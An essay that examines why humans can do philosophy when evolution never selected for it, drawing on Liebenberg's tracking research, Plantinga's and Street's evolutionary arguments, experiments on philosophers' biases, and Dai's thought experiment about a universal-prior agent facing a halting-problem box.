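Neither of them had good evidence about what foragers think about, which Louis Liebenberg has tried to supply. He was studying physics and mathematics at the University of Cape Town in the early 1980s when he became fascinated by Wallace's paradox and dropped out to learn tracking from hunters in the Kalahari. In *Tracking Science*, Liebenberg (2013) argues that tracking requires the same intellectual abilities as modern physics. If so, the ability to do science was never surplus, because hunters needed it to get food.

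He distinguishes two ways of tracking. In *systematic* tracking, the hunter gathers signs until they give a detailed picture of what the animal was doing and where it was going, and never goes beyond what he has seen before. This works well on open sand, but on hard or rocky ground it may be so slow that he never catches up with the animal. In *speculative* tracking, he forms a hypothesis about where the animal went, leaves the trail, and looks for signs further ahead, where the hypothesis predicts them. If he doesn't find them, he has to reconsider his hypothesis.

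One of Liebenberg's teachers was !Nam!kabe Molote, a master tracker of the !Xõ, a San people. !Nam!kabe once found the tracks of a lone wildebeest. He saw from the trampled ground that it had slept there, so the tracks leading away had to be from that morning. They ran straight, which meant the animal was going somewhere in particular. Further on he found several sets of prints that the same wildebeest had made on earlier days, and concluded that this was its feeding ground. It was about midday, when a wildebeest is likely to be resting in the shade. He followed the fresh tracks quietly and found it under a tree nearby.

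Tracking a wounded animal is often more work than finding it. Carruthers, drawing on Liebenberg's earlier book, explains that !Xõ hunters usually hunt in groups of two to four, with arrows poisoned with beetle larvae. The poison takes between 6 and 48 hours to work, so they may have to follow a wounded animal for days. They propose explanations for the few signs they can see, argue about which best fits those signs and what they know of the animal, and then go and look. They also learn things they have never observed. They have worked out what some of the jackal's night calls mean by studying its tracks the next day, and scientists have only recently confirmed some of what the hunters know about nocturnal animals.

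A wolf can track its prey by scent, but people have a poor sense of smell and have to work out where an animal went from signs such as a bent blade of grass. This is a good answer to Wallace's comparison of human hunters with the jaguar. Because both caught their food, he inferred that people and animals had thought about equally hard.

Liebenberg's best example of a new discovery is his own. Near Cape Town he found the tracks of a caracal, a wild cat, which had pounced to the left, twisted round and jumped back to the right. A bird would have flown away after the first pounce, so he supposed that the cat had been chasing a mouse. But he couldn't find any mouse tracks, and the second jump had left deep prints although the cat had hardly moved forward. The next morning he realised that it must have jumped straight up to catch a bird in the air, which he had not known caracals could do.

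The reasoning is impressive, but it is weak evidence about foragers. Liebenberg had studied physics and the philosophy of science, no meal depended on the answer, and he doubted he would ever see a caracal do it. The example shows that tracks can prompt someone to form a new theory. The wildebeest example is better evidence of what hunters need, but !Nam!kabe explained that trail from what he already knew about wildebeest.

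Liebenberg also compares trackers to physicists because both explain what they see by inferring something they can't see. A physicist infers a particle from its trail in a detector, much as a hunter infers an antelope from its tracks. Carruthers accepts much of the comparison but not the claim that tracking is a science, because a scientist wants to know how some part of nature works in general, while a hunter wants to kill and eat a particular animal. Carruthers thinks scientists and hunters may still reason in the same way, and that people are born with nearly everything they need for science except the right beliefs, tools and social conditions.

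### Doubts about the tracking evidence

Liebenberg spent time with only a few hunters. Some of his evidence concerns persistence hunting, in which people chase an animal through the hottest part of the day until it collapses from overheating. Pickering and Bunn objected in 2007 that his four runners were perhaps "uncommonly good at this particular rare technique or were lucky twice". Liebenberg (2008), in *The Relevance of Persistence Hunting to Human Evolution*, replied that luck played no part, because the men had been confident beforehand that conditions were right and that they would succeed. He had spent 46 days with hunters who used the method, and in the right conditions it worked much more often than hunting with a bow. This is a fair answer about luck, but the men may still have been unusually good, and Liebenberg himself describes !Nam!kabe as one of the last traditional masters.

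A band might need only a few exceptional trackers, since the others can share the meat. Liebenberg says that the intellectual abilities that science requires were necessary "at least among the most intelligent members" of a band. But as with Darwin's snare, if everybody eats what the best tracker finds, his talent spreads only to the extent that he or his relatives have more surviving children than their neighbours.

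Anthropologists have also objected to treating living San as evidence about the distant past. In *Rock art, the art of tracking, and cybertracking*, Tomaselli (2001) describes accompanying San hunters in the central Kalahari. They were still excellent trackers, but their dogs sniffed out and cornered the animal while the hunters followed on donkeys. Quotas limited their hunting, and he thought the real "thinking" often went into hunting out of season without the authorities finding out. He blames films and news reports, more than Liebenberg's books, for the image of an ancient people in mystical contact with their prey. Practices also vary from place to place. According to the archaeologist Lenssen-Erz, the Ju|'hoansi of northern Namibia still hunt in traditional ways and use their tracking skills daily.

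In *Tracking Knowledge*, a thesis on trackers who record wildlife with software that Liebenberg designed, Du Plessis (2010) warns that scientists tend to absorb other people's knowledge under a "universalizing umbrella" of their own. The same worry applies to Liebenberg's account of the hunt. He describes it in terms he learned from the philosophy of science, such as hypothesis, prediction and refutation, so it is not surprising that the hunt looks like science. Still, his hunters went to check whether the lioness near their camp had left, and that was a test whatever we call it.

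Tomaselli praises Liebenberg for insisting that tracking is a learned skill. In the 1980s, the South African army had found it convenient to suggest that San recruits were born with it. A zoologist who joined a 1952 expedition to the Kalahari told Tomaselli that the San had taught him to recognise individual tracks, but that he never learned to do more than follow them one at a time. If tracking is learned, selection can't have favoured the skill itself, but it could have favoured whatever allows people to learn it. In *The Origin of Science*, another work from 2013, Liebenberg suggests that this inborn ability may be scientific reasoning.

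It is hard to say when tracking evolved. Liebenberg traces systematic tracking back about two million years to *Homo erectus*, partly because cut marks on bones from that time suggest that hunters got to the meat before scavengers did. The earliest direct evidence he cites for speculative tracking is from about 70,000 years ago, when people in southern Africa already had the bow. He reasons that animals watch the trail behind them, so an archer who simply followed it would never get close enough to shoot. Bow hunting can show that people were already able to reason in this way, but it came too late to explain how they gained that ability, since *Homo sapiens* was well over 100,000 years old by then.

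Liebenberg was still working on the problem in 2026. In one of his slides in *The CyberTracker Story*, he writes that resolving the paradox requires showing that tracking involves the same reasoning as physics and mathematics. The case for physics is fairly good, but the case for mathematics is much weaker, because a proof about infinite sets does not explain visible signs and cannot be checked by following a trail.

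### Astronomy in place of philosophy

All this may be taking the puzzle too seriously. The parody of Dai's essay, *It seems like human astronomy is more effective*, follows his argument almost sentence by sentence. It replaces his example of an intelligent machine that could not do philosophy with a webcam that could not make out distant stars and a weasel that supposedly sees only a dim blur and has no idea what it is missing. It suggests that the ability to see stars may be almost universal in "eye space", or may have been dumb luck, which would explain why we have met no aliens, since they can't see where they are going.

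An argument *proves too much* if the same steps would also establish something we know to be false. Dai's reasoning would also make it surprising that people can drive, since our ancestors never needed to. But driving isn't surprising, because it depends on judging speed and distance and on coordinating hands and feet, all of which were useful long before there were roads.

In the discussion of the parody, someone who had looked at the sky without glasses reported that one eye could barely see the stars but could surely have seen a predator. A faint star is harder to see than a large, nearby leopard, so an eye only just good enough to spot leopards would leave its owner unable to do astronomy. Liebenberg's comparison has the same weakness, since a mind might be good enough to track a wildebeest without being good enough to invent probability theory.

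Even if the parody succeeds, it leaves a puzzle about activities such as philosophy, higher mathematics and theoretical physics, for which we have no story as good as the one about driving. Wallace's own list of mysterious faculties covered space, time, eternity and infinity, but also artistic feeling, geometry and arithmetic. So the parody gives us a reason to ask about abstract thought in general, rather than philosophy alone, unless something sets philosophy apart.

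### What sets philosophy apart

Human philosophical progress is surprising partly because philosophers seldom find out that they were wrong. A tracker who predicts that an antelope went round the left side of a hill can walk there and look. Suppose one way of guessing is right 60 per cent of the time and another is no better than tossing a coin. It takes about 150 guesses with known results to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. A hunter who checks ten guesses a day can do this in about two weeks, but a philosopher working on a question like free will may never have a result to check.

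Foragers also had questions like that, including one in the story of the lioness. On the night she was near the camp, !Nam!kabe felt a burning sensation under his armpits from time to time and took it as a sign that she was stalking them. Each time, the men shouted, banged on pots and threw sticks into the dark. In the morning they read from her tracks that she had come towards the camp, stopped when she heard the noise, and gone away to sleep. The tracks they described showed only one approach, so most of the alarms were probably false. But a false alarm led only to a little shouting, and ignoring a real one could have led to a death, so the men had no good reason to find out how often the feeling was right. The same people could reason with great care about tracks and much less carefully about a feeling, because they regularly discovered their mistakes only when reading tracks.

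Mathematicians do not get corrections from antelopes either, but they have proof. Philosophers have no such method, and often the method is what they disagree about. A tracker may doubt whether the lioness turned back, but he does not need to ask what makes one explanation better than another in order to get his dinner. Hunters must sometimes have faced problems that none of their methods fitted, such as an unfamiliar animal or a country they had never seen. Even then, they would usually have learned fairly soon whether their new idea worked. (They also had to persuade each other which trail to follow, and some researchers think that persuasion did more than hunting to shape human reasoning.)

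Dai's premise is therefore too strong. Foragers often needed to form hypotheses, argue about them and drop them when the evidence went against them, and selection could well have favoured people who did this well. But it is hard to see how selection could have favoured people for being right about infinity, since being right would not have given them more children.

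## Why reliable philosophical judgement needs its own explanation

Selection might still have favoured people who argued well about infinity, if winning arguments brought them allies or mates. But a person can argue well about a question and still get it wrong. Most philosophers could probably explain the case for taking one box in Newcomb's problem and the case for taking two. Yet whichever answer is correct, at least 61 per cent of those who answered the question in the 2020 survey did not choose it.

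To explain philosophical progress, we have to explain both why humans can ask abstract questions and think up arguments about them, and why their philosophical judgement is *reliable*, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs. Without reliable judgement, philosophers would change their minds but make no progress. Even a new distinction or method contributes to progress only if people can tell that it is better than the old one.

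### Plantinga's argument

In an 1881 letter, Darwin described a "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of a mind descended from those of lower animals were worth anything. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga turned this doubt into an argument against naturalism, which he defines as the belief that there is no God or anything like God. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, he objects to combining evolution with naturalism, not to evolution itself.

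1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our faculties are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate.
2. Anyone who accepts both and sees this has a reason to stop believing that her faculties are reliable.
3. She then has a reason to doubt everything those faculties lead her to believe.
4. Her belief in naturalism and evolution is one of those things, so she cannot rationally hold it.

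Most of Plantinga's argument defends the first premise. He points out that selection acts on what animals do, and on what they believe only if their beliefs affect what they do. He imagines creatures much like us on another planet and considers four possibilities. Their beliefs might have no effect on their behaviour. They might affect it only through the physical properties of neurons, whatever the beliefs are about, much as a soprano's high note can shatter a glass whatever the word she is singing means. What the creatures believe might also affect their behaviour, either in ways that harm them or in ways that help them survive.

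We would expect selection to favour true beliefs only in the last case, and Plantinga argues that false ones could often produce the same behaviour. He imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who sees a tiger and wants to stroke it, but survives because he believes that the best way to stroke a tiger is to run away from it.

Plantinga then ignores the case of harmful beliefs as very unlikely. He roughly estimates a 0.7 probability that the content of beliefs has no effect on behaviour. He puts the chance of reliable faculties at 0.2 if content has no effect and 0.9 if it does, which gives a total of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. He admits that the idea of an exact calculation is laughable, but thinks the answer must be either below a half or unknowable.

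Plantinga's argument in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* (2000) would still work if we couldn't know how likely our minds are to be reliable, given naturalism and evolution. He describes a space traveller who finds a radio-like object on a distant planet. It produces English sentences about things she can't check, such as whether Caesar had eggs on toast on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. Since she doesn't know who made the object or why, she has no reason to believe the sentences.

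The 0.7 is the weakest figure because it depends on a view many philosophers reject, that a belief's content has no effect on behaviour if the belief is a physical state of the brain. Plantinga therefore has a second argument for those who think that having a certain content is the same as being in a certain physical state. He gives each belief an even chance of being true, so if a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, the chance that at least three quarters of them are true is less than 1 in 10⁵⁸.

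Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?*, objects that giving a belief an even chance of being true assumes the unreliability Plantinga is trying to prove. Suppose a predator is present half the time, and a creature's belief that one is present is right only half the time. By Bayes's theorem, the creature must form this belief just as often when there is no predator as when there is one, so the belief is useless for detecting predators.

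### Where true beliefs help

The usual reply to Plantinga is that true beliefs about food, predators and tools help people survive. W. V. Quine wrote that creatures who keep drawing the wrong lessons from experience have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". In Plantinga's example, Paul survives meeting a tiger because his mistakes happen to cancel out. But he also has to find water, avoid snakes and make a spear, and his mistakes are unlikely to cancel out every time.

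Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, argue that selection can only act on variants that actually occur. Zebras run from lions instead of shooting them because no zebra was ever born with a machine gun, not because running works better. Likewise, we can imagine systems of false beliefs that would have kept our ancestors alive, but Plantinga would have to show that some of our ancestors had them.

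Plantinga's example of a tribe who think that everything is a witch is harder to dismiss. They believe that some witches are good to eat and others are likely to eat them. If they are right about which things are edible and which are dangerous, they will survive as well as anyone, even though nearly all their beliefs are strictly false.

The tribe is right about everything that matters for eating, so the example gives us little reason to distrust our beliefs about food. But they are wrong about what kinds of things exist, which is a philosophical question, and nothing that happens to them will correct the mistake. The example is therefore a much better reason to distrust metaphysics than perception.

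Plantinga and his critics come close to agreeing that evolution may not have made us reliable at philosophy. Plantinga says that even if survival did make true beliefs likely, this would not extend to philosophical or highly abstract beliefs, because hardly anyone needs Gödel's theorems to survive and reproduce. Fitelson and Sober want to estimate reliability separately for each subject instead of asking whether the great bulk of our beliefs are true. They would not be surprised if evolution had made us very reliable about practical matters and less gifted at philosophy, theology and theoretical science. Plantinga also mentions Evan Fales's suggestion that the doubt in Darwin's letter concerned only religious, philosophical and theoretical beliefs.

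None of this shows that our philosophical beliefs are mostly false. Fitelson and Sober point out that a way of reasoning that works in one area may also work in another. Their example is a rule of logic, which might be good both for avoiding tigers and for doing quantum physics. But in each case we would need a reason to think that the reasoning works in the new area too.

### Reliability about logic

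Logic is probably the best case. Schechter's *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?* starts from the fact that our considered beliefs about logic are mostly true. We can easily understand how Arthur Conan Doyle could be reliable about Sherlock Holmes, since he made Holmes up. We also understand roughly how people can be reliable about tables and trees, which they can see. But we didn't make up the laws of logic and we can't see them, so it would be an amazing coincidence if we just happened to get them right.

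Schechter argues that we are reliable about logic because we reason reliably, and that reasoning reliably helped our ancestors. Suppose someone knows that a predator is in one of two groves and then learns that it isn't in the first. She is safer if she concludes that it is in the second. Deduction is useful here even though the conclusion adds no new information, because she learned the two facts separately and has to combine them to work out where the predator is.

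That explains why people should reason well about predators. Schechter also needs to explain why the same rules work for any subject. Part of the answer may be that general tools are more efficient. He points out that a creature without the concept "or" could manage with special concepts such as "blue-or-green", but it would need a huge number of them, and more each time it learned a new word. Separate rules of inference for leopards and berries would be similarly wasteful.

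The rules of logic also hold in every possible situation, whereas our ancestors faced only actual ones. But people who make plans have to reason about many situations that never arise, and a rule that failed in some of them would lead to bad plans. Schechter claims only that an evolutionary explanation is possible, not that logic evolved in just this way.

The obvious objection is that people are often bad at logic, but Schechter regards their errors mostly as slips in applying rules that are themselves reliable. In a well-known puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is the A and the 7, but only about one person in ten gets it right. Schechter's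 view is plausible because most people accept the answer once someone explains it.

Even perfect logic would not make anyone a reliable philosopher. Valid reasoning leads from true premises to true conclusions, but most disagreements between philosophers are about the premises. Small doubts about each premise also add up. If an argument has twenty independent premises and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only about 36 per cent.

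### Street's dilemma

Ethics looks much worse than logic in this respect. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad, or give us reasons to act, independently of all our attitudes. According to realists, cruelty would be wrong even if everyone still approved of it after careful thought.

Street claims that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks we should look after our own children and return favours. A creature that saw kinship as a reason to attack someone would leave few descendants. Selection acted on simple feelings that certain things call for certain responses, rather than directly on moral opinions, which people don't inherit through their genes. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that they ought to kill other men's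 babies, and our considered moral views would probably be different too.

The realist has to decide whether evolution's influence on our values had anything to do with moral truth. If it didn't, Street says, then letting evolution shape our values was like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. You might arrive, but only by remarkable luck, so the realist should conclude that most of our values are probably mistaken.

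Street thinks it is bad science to claim that selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths, because there is a simpler explanation. Parents who feel that they must protect their children will have more surviving children whether or not there is an independent fact that they must, so the moral truth adds nothing to the explanation. She concludes that truths about value depend on our attitudes.

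Some realists defend the claim that selection tracked moral truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues more surprisingly that evolution gives realists no new problem, whether the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad is true or false. If the claim is true, selection led us close to the truth without tracking it, because it made us enjoy things and value enjoyment. If it is false, we are badly wrong about value, and realists should admit it.

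Skarsaune shows that a realist can consistently believe that our values are roughly right. But this doesn't make the agreement between our values and the moral facts any less lucky. We have to start by trusting a judgement about pleasure that selection would have given us whether or not it was true.

Another common reply is that Street's argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) argues that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Perhaps what I should do depends on my attitudes, but it would be very strange if what I should believe about the age of the Earth did too.

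This is a strong reply, but the two cases differ. People who are wrong about what counts as evidence for a tiger are more likely to be eaten, so selection would have favoured being fairly good at judging evidence of that kind. Being good at judging what counts as evidence for a theory of time gave no similar advantage. Street's argument may therefore give us little reason to doubt our ordinary standards of evidence but still be a serious problem for philosophers who apply those standards to metaphysics.

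Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, rejects the popular arguments that rely on moral truth being irrelevant to natural selection, but thinks evolution gives us a different reason to doubt our moral outlook. Whales have horizontal tails because they are descended from land mammals that flexed their spines up and down when they ran. Fish have vertical tails and swim well too. If our moral outlook is a similar accident of ancestry, we have to ask why we should trust it over the outlook of an equally intelligent species with a different history.

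### Nagel's alternative

In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), the philosopher Thomas Nagel agrees with Street that moral realism conflicts with a purely Darwinian account of our values. Street rejects realism, but Nagel argues that realism is true and the Darwinian account must therefore be wrong. He is more confident that pain is really bad than that natural selection explains why we think so.

Nagel makes a related claim about reasoning. He thinks evolution could explain why we trust our eyes, because we can step back from what we seem to see and ask whether it's accurate. But when we notice that two of our beliefs contradict each other, we can't step back in the same way, since we would have to use reason to check reason. Anyone who says that we can trust reason because it evolved is already relying on it. Nagel, who is an atheist, suggests that nature itself has some built-in tendency to produce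 conscious creatures who can discover what is true and good.

If this were right, it would remove much of Dai's puzzle. Brigham (2019) replies in *Neural Reuse and the Evolution of Higher Cognition* that no such tendency is needed, because logic and mathematics use brain regions that evolved for older tasks such as perception and movement. That could explain how people came to do mathematics at all, but they might still get wrong answers when using these regions.

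The stronger reply is that Nagel's theory doesn't explain reliability either. We know nothing about the tendency it proposes except that it is supposed to produce minds like ours, and we could just as easily have proposed one that produces confident minds with false beliefs. It's also odd that a universe that tends to produce understanding has produced creatures so much better at physics than at metaphysics. Nagel is right that we can't justify reason without using it, but every theory faces this problem. Fitelson and Sober make the same point against Plantinga, arguing that someone who believes an honest God designed our minds also has to trust her own mind when she thinks about God.

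### Truths that depend on us

Dai raised a related question in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*. If the universal prior is the wrong starting point for reasoning, that seems to have nothing to do with human psychology. A machine that couldn't see the mistake would be defective. But in ethics, Dai thought that objective truth either doesn't exist or is much harder to find, and that "morality" might just be our name for something complicated and specific to human minds. The difference puzzled him because ethics and decision theory are both about what one ought to do. He also wasn't sure that his intuition about the defective machine was correct, or how anyone could tell.

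How much we have to explain depends on whether moral truths exist independently of us. If they depend on what humans would value after careful reflection, it is no great coincidence that humans have some insight into them, much as it is no coincidence that Conan Doyle knew about Holmes after inventing him. We could still make moral mistakes by reflecting too little or getting the facts wrong, but we would not have to explain how evolution led us towards truths that are independent of us.

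We can't deal with all of philosophy this way. Matthew Adelstein (Bentham's Bulldog) points out in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026) that our attitudes have nothing to do with whether God exists. The same is true of whether the present moment is special or all times are equally real. Even someone who thinks moral truths depend on our attitudes presumably doesn't think that this philosophical claim is itself true because of our attitudes. Adelstein thinks people do know some things of this kind, although evolution never selected anyone for knowing them.

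He is right that such truths would not depend on us, but it is less clear that we know many of them. In the 2009 survey of philosophers, 26 per cent favoured the view that nothing singles out the present, 16 per cent the view that something does, and 58 per cent gave some other answer. Philosophers may not be reliable about time, in which case there is no reliability to explain. They agree more about belief in God, which most of them reject, but that agreement could come from shared culture or from who chooses to study philosophy.

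So the questions where reliable judgement would be most surprising are mostly the ones where we have the least evidence of it. Logic and probability theory are the important exceptions. They don't seem to depend on our attitudes, and people have made obvious progress on them, but they are also more closely connected to practical life than theories of time are.

### Experiments on philosophers

One way to look for unreliable judgement is to change something that can't affect the truth and see whether people's answers change. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman varied the order in which they presented moral scenarios. They asked 324 professional philosophers, 753 academics in other fields and 1,389 people outside universities to rate how good or bad each action was on a seven-point scale.

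One pair of scenarios came from the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, you can save them by switching it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, you can save them only by pushing someone into its path. Most people think pushing is worse. But people who considered pushing first tended to judge switching more harshly, so they were more likely to rate the two actions as equally bad.

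The order made about as much difference to the philosophers as to everyone else. It also affected what the philosophers said afterwards about general principles, such as the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. Some of them seem to have chosen principles to fit the judgements they had just made, rather than using their principles to correct unstable judgements about cases, as we might have hoped.

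In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman again found order effects in the trolley problem. They also tested a version of a famous choice about a deadly disease. In the original, 600 people are at risk, and a programme that will save 200 sounds better than one under which 400 will die, though the outcomes are the same. Such differences in wording affected philosophers as much as other academics. Making people wait and encouraging them to consider other descriptions of the case did not help. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or that they already had a settled opinion, did no better.

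Later results are slightly more favourable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists showed some of the biases, but in some cases they did slightly better than the laypeople.

These experiments show that philosophical training gives little protection against irrelevant influences on moral judgement, at least in difficult cases like these. I doubt that changing the order of the questions would persuade many philosophers that torturing people for fun is acceptable. The experiments also have little bearing on Street's problem. An order effect pushes different people in different directions, so researchers can find it by comparing groups. If evolution had given everyone the same false belief about value, all the groups would agree, and comparing them wouldn't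 reveal the error.

### Whether argument can correct intuitions

Philosophers don't simply accept their first intuitions, so argument and criticism may correct the errors in them. Street considers this suggestion and replies that we can only judge some of our values by relying on others. If selection distorted all of them, the values we rely on to correct the others are distorted too.

Argument can help us more if we know which of our beliefs to trust. Suppose I hold three independent beliefs with probabilities of 99, 90 and 60 per cent, and then discover that they can't all be true. If those figures are accurate, I should give up the third, which now has an 86 per cent chance of being false. But if my confidence has nothing to do with the truth, I may well give up a true belief and keep a false one. My remaining beliefs will be consistent either way. Bentham's Bulldog also worries that careful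 reasoning might only make people's beliefs more coherent, without correcting their starting points.

Probability theory shows how argument can succeed. De Méré's intuition about two dice was false, but anyone could count the 36 possible results of a throw and see that they were equally likely. These simple judgements were reliable enough to correct his more ambitious one.

The equivalent of counting dice is much harder to find in ethics or metaphysics. Some philosophers think we can recognise certain moral truths by reason alone, independently of our evolved feelings. Others deny it, and Mogensen treats this as one of the main disagreements about how much of morality evolution can undermine. Facts and logic can still expose particular mistakes. Someone who defends a custom because it prevents disease may be wrong about whether it does, and someone with two contradictory principles has to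 give up at least one of them.

This would be enough for some progress, but we can't assume it would eventually correct every error. One of Dai's readers pointed out that a mistake might also affect how we look for mistakes. An expected utility maximiser that can't question its prior will never discover that the prior is wrong, and if humans had a blind spot like that, we would never notice it either.

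## The view that nearly all intelligent minds can do philosophy

According to Dai's first explanation, a maximiser like that is a rare exception, and nearly every other intelligent mind can do philosophy. A mind that can model the world can usually model itself as part of it, and can then ask whether its own ways of thinking are any good. The ability to do philosophy would therefore have evolved along with intelligence, and it is fairly easy to explain why intelligence was useful to our ancestors.

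Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* makes the fullest case for this view. It starts from the idea that philosophers, at their best, find new ways of dividing up the world. For example, speed and material are good concepts for thinking about a spinning gear because once you know both, knowing about one fragment of the metal gives you almost no extra help in predicting another. Good concepts also carry over to new cases. Phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, didn't carry over because it needed a positive weight in some materials and a negative weight in metals, which get heavier when they burn.

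Good concepts save effort because they let a mind think about chemistry, for example, without thinking about everything else. Every mind with limited time and memory needs to save effort, so Ruthenis concludes that "any efficient bounded agent" would become a competent philosopher about whatever concerned it.

Part of this conclusion follows from how Ruthenis defines a general intelligence: a system that can discover new concepts of this kind and use them to pursue its goals. A mind that couldn't do so would not count, however good it was at getting what it wanted. Under this definition, it's unsurprising that intelligent minds have the ability, but we still have to ask why evolution produced that sort of intelligence.

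The argument also works better for chemistry than for philosophy. Chemists gave up phlogiston because they kept having to invent new excuses for its failed predictions. A mind could replace every concept that predicted badly without asking how much evidence a new concept needs, or whether prediction is the right test. Dai's maximiser is supposed to show that a mind can be superb at prediction and still be unable to question its own methods. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, an essay from April 2026, Williamson regards philosophy as a science, though not a natural one, much like mathematics or computer science. If he is right, the difference between chemistry and philosophy would be smaller, and a mind that was good at mathematics or computer science would probably manage philosophy too.

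### An agent with a universal prior

Dai's maximiser needs some probabilities to start from before it has seen anything. It gets them from the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Imagine a universal Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, and write its program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines the prior probability M(x) of a string of observations x as the chance that the machine's output begins with x. Any particular program p that is ℓ(p) bits long comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so

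M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out programs that only add bits to a shorter one already in it. A ten-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a twenty-bit program about one in a million. To predict the next observation, the agent divides the probability of the longer string by the probability of what it has already seen, so the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

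We can also write the prior as a mixture of hypotheses:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−K(v)) × v(x) over all hypotheses v

Here v(x) is the probability of the string x under hypothesis v, and K(v) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes v. Suppose the hypothesis "each bit is a fair coin toss" takes 5 bits to describe and "every bit is 1" takes 10. Before seeing anything, the agent favours the fair coin by 32 to 1. It then sees twenty 1s in a row. The probability of this is 2^(−20) under the fair coin hypothesis and 1 under the other, so the agent now favours "every bit is 1" by 2^15, or about 33,000, to 1.

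An agent like this will eventually learn any pattern that a program can generate, without being told which patterns to look for. By most standards it would be extremely intelligent. But it has no procedure for revising its prior, because all its reasoning about evidence starts from that prior.

### The box that should not exist

In *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), Dai imagined aliens who sell sealed boxes that solve the halting problem, which is to work out whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, so such a box would have to use physics that no computer can simulate.

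The aliens give Earth a free sample, which answers one question an hour. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and never find an error, and many people want to buy one. But the AI in charge of protecting Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It uses the universal prior, in which every hypothesis is a program, and no program gives the answers that the box is supposed to give. The AI therefore starts with a probability of zero that the aliens are telling the truth. Bayesian updating multiplies this probability by a number that depends on the evidence, so it stays at zero. The AI concludes that the sample has been right by chance.

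A human scientist might well come to believe the aliens after enough tests. A prior based on a more powerful kind of computer, one that can solve the ordinary halting problem, would not fix the AI. That computer has a halting problem of its own, and the new prior gives zero probability to a box that solves it. Dai had hoped to avoid this by measuring how simple something is by its shortest description in set theory, the language in which mathematicians can state nearly everything they study. He then realised that no description in set theory picks out a device that decides whether any given statement of set theory is true. A comment on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* extends the point to every formalisation of induction that the same arguments cover.

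One of Dai's readers asked whether he had any reason, other than intuition, to prefer the humans' judgment to the prior. Dai had ended his 2005 message by asking whether induction is impossible to formalise, whether nobody has found the right formalism yet, or whether our intuition is wrong.

### What the agent can still predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied to *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* that the agent's predictions about the box would be as good as any human's, because "the human is in there somewhere". The universal prior covers every computable way of making predictions, presumably including the human way.

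There is a simple theorem behind this. M(x) is a sum of terms, none of which is negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them. For every hypothesis v and every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(v)) × v(x)

We can measure a prediction's error in bits by taking minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. Someone who was certain and right has an error of zero, someone who gave the true outcome 50 per cent has an error of one bit, and someone who gave it 25 per cent has an error of two. Taking logarithms of both sides of the inequality shows that the agent's total error is never more than the total error of v plus K(v). If a program of 1,000 bits could describe how some forecaster makes predictions, then the agent's total error can exceed that forecaster's by at most 1,000 bits, however many predictions they make.

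The theorem requires only the forecaster to be computable, not the world. According to *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), the universal prior matches a large class of rival methods up to a constant, even in an environment that no program can generate. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) quotes the statistician Schervish's joke that nature, as far as he knows, doesn't share statisticians' computational limits.

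The agent would therefore learn to rely on the box. "The box's next answer will pass any check we can make" is a short rule, perhaps 100 bits long, and the agent would soon do nearly as well as someone who believes it. The agent never gives weight to the box being what the aliens say it is, but it can give weight to the box being an imitation. One of Dai's readers suggested a box that is right about every program that has a proof of halting shorter than some absurdly large length. No test that fits in our universe could distinguish this box from a genuine one. Finney (2005) wondered in *Re: is induction unformalizable?* whether we could even rule out an ordinary computer running a very fast algorithm that humans hadn't discovered.

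In a variant from the discussion of *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, the aliens sell a sheet of paper with a thousand binary digits of Chaitin's omega, a number that encodes solutions to the halting problem. People verify a few digits right away and a few more over several generations. The commenter argued that the agent would always give the next digit a 50 per cent chance of being right, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can produce them. But the agent can read the sheet, and a very short program can predict that the next digit verified will match the one on the paper.

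Dai had a better example. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of 1s that a Turing machine with n states can write on a blank tape before it stops. BB(2^100) takes only a few symbols to name, but only an enormous program could compute it, so the universal prior gives it almost no weight. A human could take seriously the idea that a stream of bits spells out BB(2^100) and write down a formula for the next bit, though she couldn't work out whether the formula gives 0 or 1. The theorem covers predictions that people state as actual probabilities, and Dai saw no reason to forbid formulas.

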